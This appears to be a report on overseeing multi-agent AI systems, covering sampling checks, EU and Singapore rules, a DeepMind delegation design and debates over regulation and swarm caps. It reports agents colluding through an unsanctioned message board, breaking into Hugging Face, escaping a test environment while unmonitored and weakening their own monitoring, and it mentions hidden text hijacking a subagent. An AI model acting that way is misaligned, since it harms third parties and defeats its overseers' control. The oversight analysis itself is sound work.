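The recruiter could notice a faulty subagent by reading only a sample of the applications. Reading all 5,000 at two minutes each would take 167 hours, but reading 250 would take about a working day. If one subagent had wrongly rejected 50 of its 100 applicants, a random sample of 250 would miss all 50 about 8% of the time. Taking five applications from each subagent would lower this to about 3%. Sampling works better here than it did for Claude Code's approver because one faulty subagent makes many mistakes.

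Being aware of over-reliance may not help much. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who knew they were being evaluated still let most of the dangerous commands through.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so an AI reviewer couldn't count as one of the two. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule.

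### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance over binding rules. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a ministry statement from January, describes the country's framework as guidance for organisations. The version published in May by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), explicitly covers supervising agents and subagents.

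IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Because nobody can hold a supervising agent to account, a company that ties one agent to another would have to trace every chain of agents up to a person or a department. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have trouble when agents start subagents.

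It also advises that an agent's permissions should be the minimum for the task, expire, and not pass to another agent. They should never exceed those of the user who authorised the agent. By this standard, Anthropic's Managed Agents can give subagents too much access, since every agent in a session shares the same credentials.

IMDA wants people to approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. If the system cannot reach an approver, it should refuse. For other actions, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight becomes "impractical at scale" and suggests, among other measures, having agents monitor other agents. An AI may therefore be the immediate supervisor, as long as people still make the most important decisions.

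Companies should also check their human approvers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's action and how fast they respond. These measures are easy to collect, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, so planting errors to see whether approvers catch them would be a better test.

One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, a company that automates office work. Dayos scored its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Agents now close the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer samples their records every two weeks. For another 30%, an agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. Agents don't touch the remaining 10%, so engineers still deal with 40% of requests. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences, but this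 figure doesn't measure how much of the engineers' time it saved.

At Stability Solutions, another of the companies, internal agents choose what information is available to Howard, an agent that talks to outsiders. Employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard sees them, which guards against attacks, but the internal agents still determine what Howard could leak. IMDA advises companies to prefer fixed rules to controls that depend on a model's judgement, and a rule that kept certain files from reaching Howard would be a sensible safeguard.

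### Passing authority down a chain of agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers in more detail what should happen when one agent hands a task to another, which may hand part of it to a third. The three researchers, who all work at Google DeepMind, propose a design but haven't tested it.

Under their design, an agent passes on only the permissions a subtask needs. In the recruitment example, the lead agent might be able to read all 5,000 applications and send email. Each subagent could only read its own 100 applications and couldn't send email. If hidden text in one application hijacked a subagent, the attacker could reach 100 applications instead of 5,000 and couldn't email them anywhere.

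Some agents would need a separate check before they could delegate, because an agent that is good at a task may not be able to judge whether another agent is good at it. If a monitor detected suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel permissions all the way down the delegation chain.

Each agent would also check the work of the agent directly below it and sign a statement about the result. Agents would pass these statements up with the finished work, so that people could trace who delegated what to whom. But a signature shows who accepted the work, not whether they checked it well. A lead agent and subagents that run on the same model could all approve the same mistake. Tomašev and colleagues warn about relying on too few underlying models, but signatures don't reduce that risk.

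Responsibility would follow the same route. If agent A gives a job to B, and B gives part of it to C, then B answers to A for C's mistakes and tries to recover the loss from C. Human subcontracting works like this because subcontractors have money and customers can sue them. An agent normally has no money of its own and nobody can sue it, so the proposal includes a deposit that an agent loses if its work fails. But a deposit makes more sense for agents from different companies. In most of the cases described so far, the lead agent and its subagents work for the same company, which would be paying the deposit to itself.

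Responsibility can still become unclear in a long chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything the agents below it do or stop and ask the person for new authority. In practice, the company behind the agent or its insurer would have to accept the liability. For example, the recruiter's lead agent might have to stop and ask before sending 4,940 rejections.

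They also warn against keeping a person in the chain just to take the blame, a role researchers call a "moral crumple zone". The recruiter would be in that role if the employer held them responsible for rejecting applicants they never saw.

This checking takes time and money, and agents that skip it could undercut those that don't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want compulsory minimum checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data.

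### Proposals from governments and AI companies

The political proposals of late 2026 mostly concern the companies that build the most capable models, and deal only indirectly with chains of agents.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

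Governments could easily agree on the principle of human control while disagreeing about what control means. It could mean being able to stop fifty agents, or having to approve each of their actions. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law, so the details may take a while to settle.

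On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power to block risky training.

The speed limit matters most for AI that directs other AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Without such a limit, a new model could start directing research on its successor on its first day. The wait would give people time to test the model before it directs this research, but it wouldn't limit how much the model could direct afterwards.

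Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks companies can build powerful AI safely and authoritarian states must not build it first. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued only that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. The new proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

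OpenAI believes that AI companies, including itself, should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It began reporting on this voluntarily in September. How useful a requirement would be depends on what the reports had to contain. OpenAI's September report covered agents' running time and success rates. It left out three figures that would show how much of the supervision has passed to AI: the number of actions an AI had approved, how often people overruled an AI overseer, and how much code no person had read.

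Both companies have also voluntarily given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

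Amodei proposes making it compulsory for AI companies to admit evaluators. A good reason to do so is that a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners because they work for the state.

Unlike outsiders, embedded evaluators could look through the actions an AI approver allowed and plant harmful ones to see how many it misses. But six people can read only a tiny fraction of what Anthropic's agents produce, so they would probably need AI to choose what to read, and would then have to test that AI too.

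### Whether the rules favour incumbents

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from Amodei's proposals. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage.

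If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The law could exempt small companies, but they would face the cost as soon as they grew large enough to compete.

The timing of Anthropic's proposals has added to the suspicion. The company first called for an option to slow down in June, a few days after it confidentially filed to go public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the call was genuine and considers a slowdown impossible.

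Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Yet he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he thinks regulation can change companies' incentives. He objects to letting the industry police itself. A law with government examiners would address that objection better than evaluators chosen by the companies.

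Amodei thinks a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Some of the proposals favour the leading company more than others. The cost of an audit burdens small companies most, but a compulsory wait could most hurt the company with the strongest model. A three-month wait that applied only to the leader would let a rival three months behind catch up, whereas the leader would keep its lead if every company had to wait three months after each new model. Legislators worried about capture should therefore examine which models trigger the wait.

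### Banning large swarms of agents

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Tom Davenport (2026), who co-wrote a book on agents, proposes a much simpler rule, which is to outlaw large swarms of agents. He thinks people can stay in the loop only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and argues that nobody can keep track of what all the agents in a larger group are doing.

Davenport's best example is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. They found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face. Davenport also cites Google DeepMind researchers who expect agents to monitor one another but admit that nobody has yet worked out how. This is his strongest point, because a company that runs thousands of agents is relying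 on a kind of supervision that researchers in its own field consider an unsolved problem.

The opposing view is based on how fast agents work. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousand and that security experts want protection beyond a human in the loop. Suppose each agent takes an action every ten seconds and a person needs five seconds to approve one. Fifty agents would take 18,000 actions an hour and one person could approve 720, so approving everything would take 25 people working without a break.

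Even nine agents, which is within Davenport's limit, would need four or five people to approve every action, so a cap wouldn't let one person do it. Whether there are nine agents or thousands, most of the protection has to come from limits on what the agents can access, logs of what they did and AI monitors that read those logs.

A cap is also hard to define. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were meant to work alone, so a ban on swarms might not have covered them. A limit of ten agents per employee would hardly have affected OpenAI's research organisation in October, when researchers had, on average, about two agents each running at any time. But the same limit per task would have prevented OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

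But limits, logs and monitors have failed too. The Hugging Face agents got out of their test environment while OpenAI's monitor wasn't reading their records, and other agents later weakened their own monitoring. A program can enforce a cap without judging anyone's intentions, as Claude Code already does for users who set one. A cap would also reduce the damage when other controls failed, because fewer agents would be running.

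A cap that varied with the work would probably be better than a single cap for all work. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want oversight to depend on how critical a task is and whether anyone can reverse it. Thousands of agents looking for a proof in a sandbox with no internet access need less supervision than ten that can change hospital records. A regulator could set a low limit for agents with that kind of access, and raise it for a company that had shown that its monitors missed few of the violations it planted among its agents' actions.
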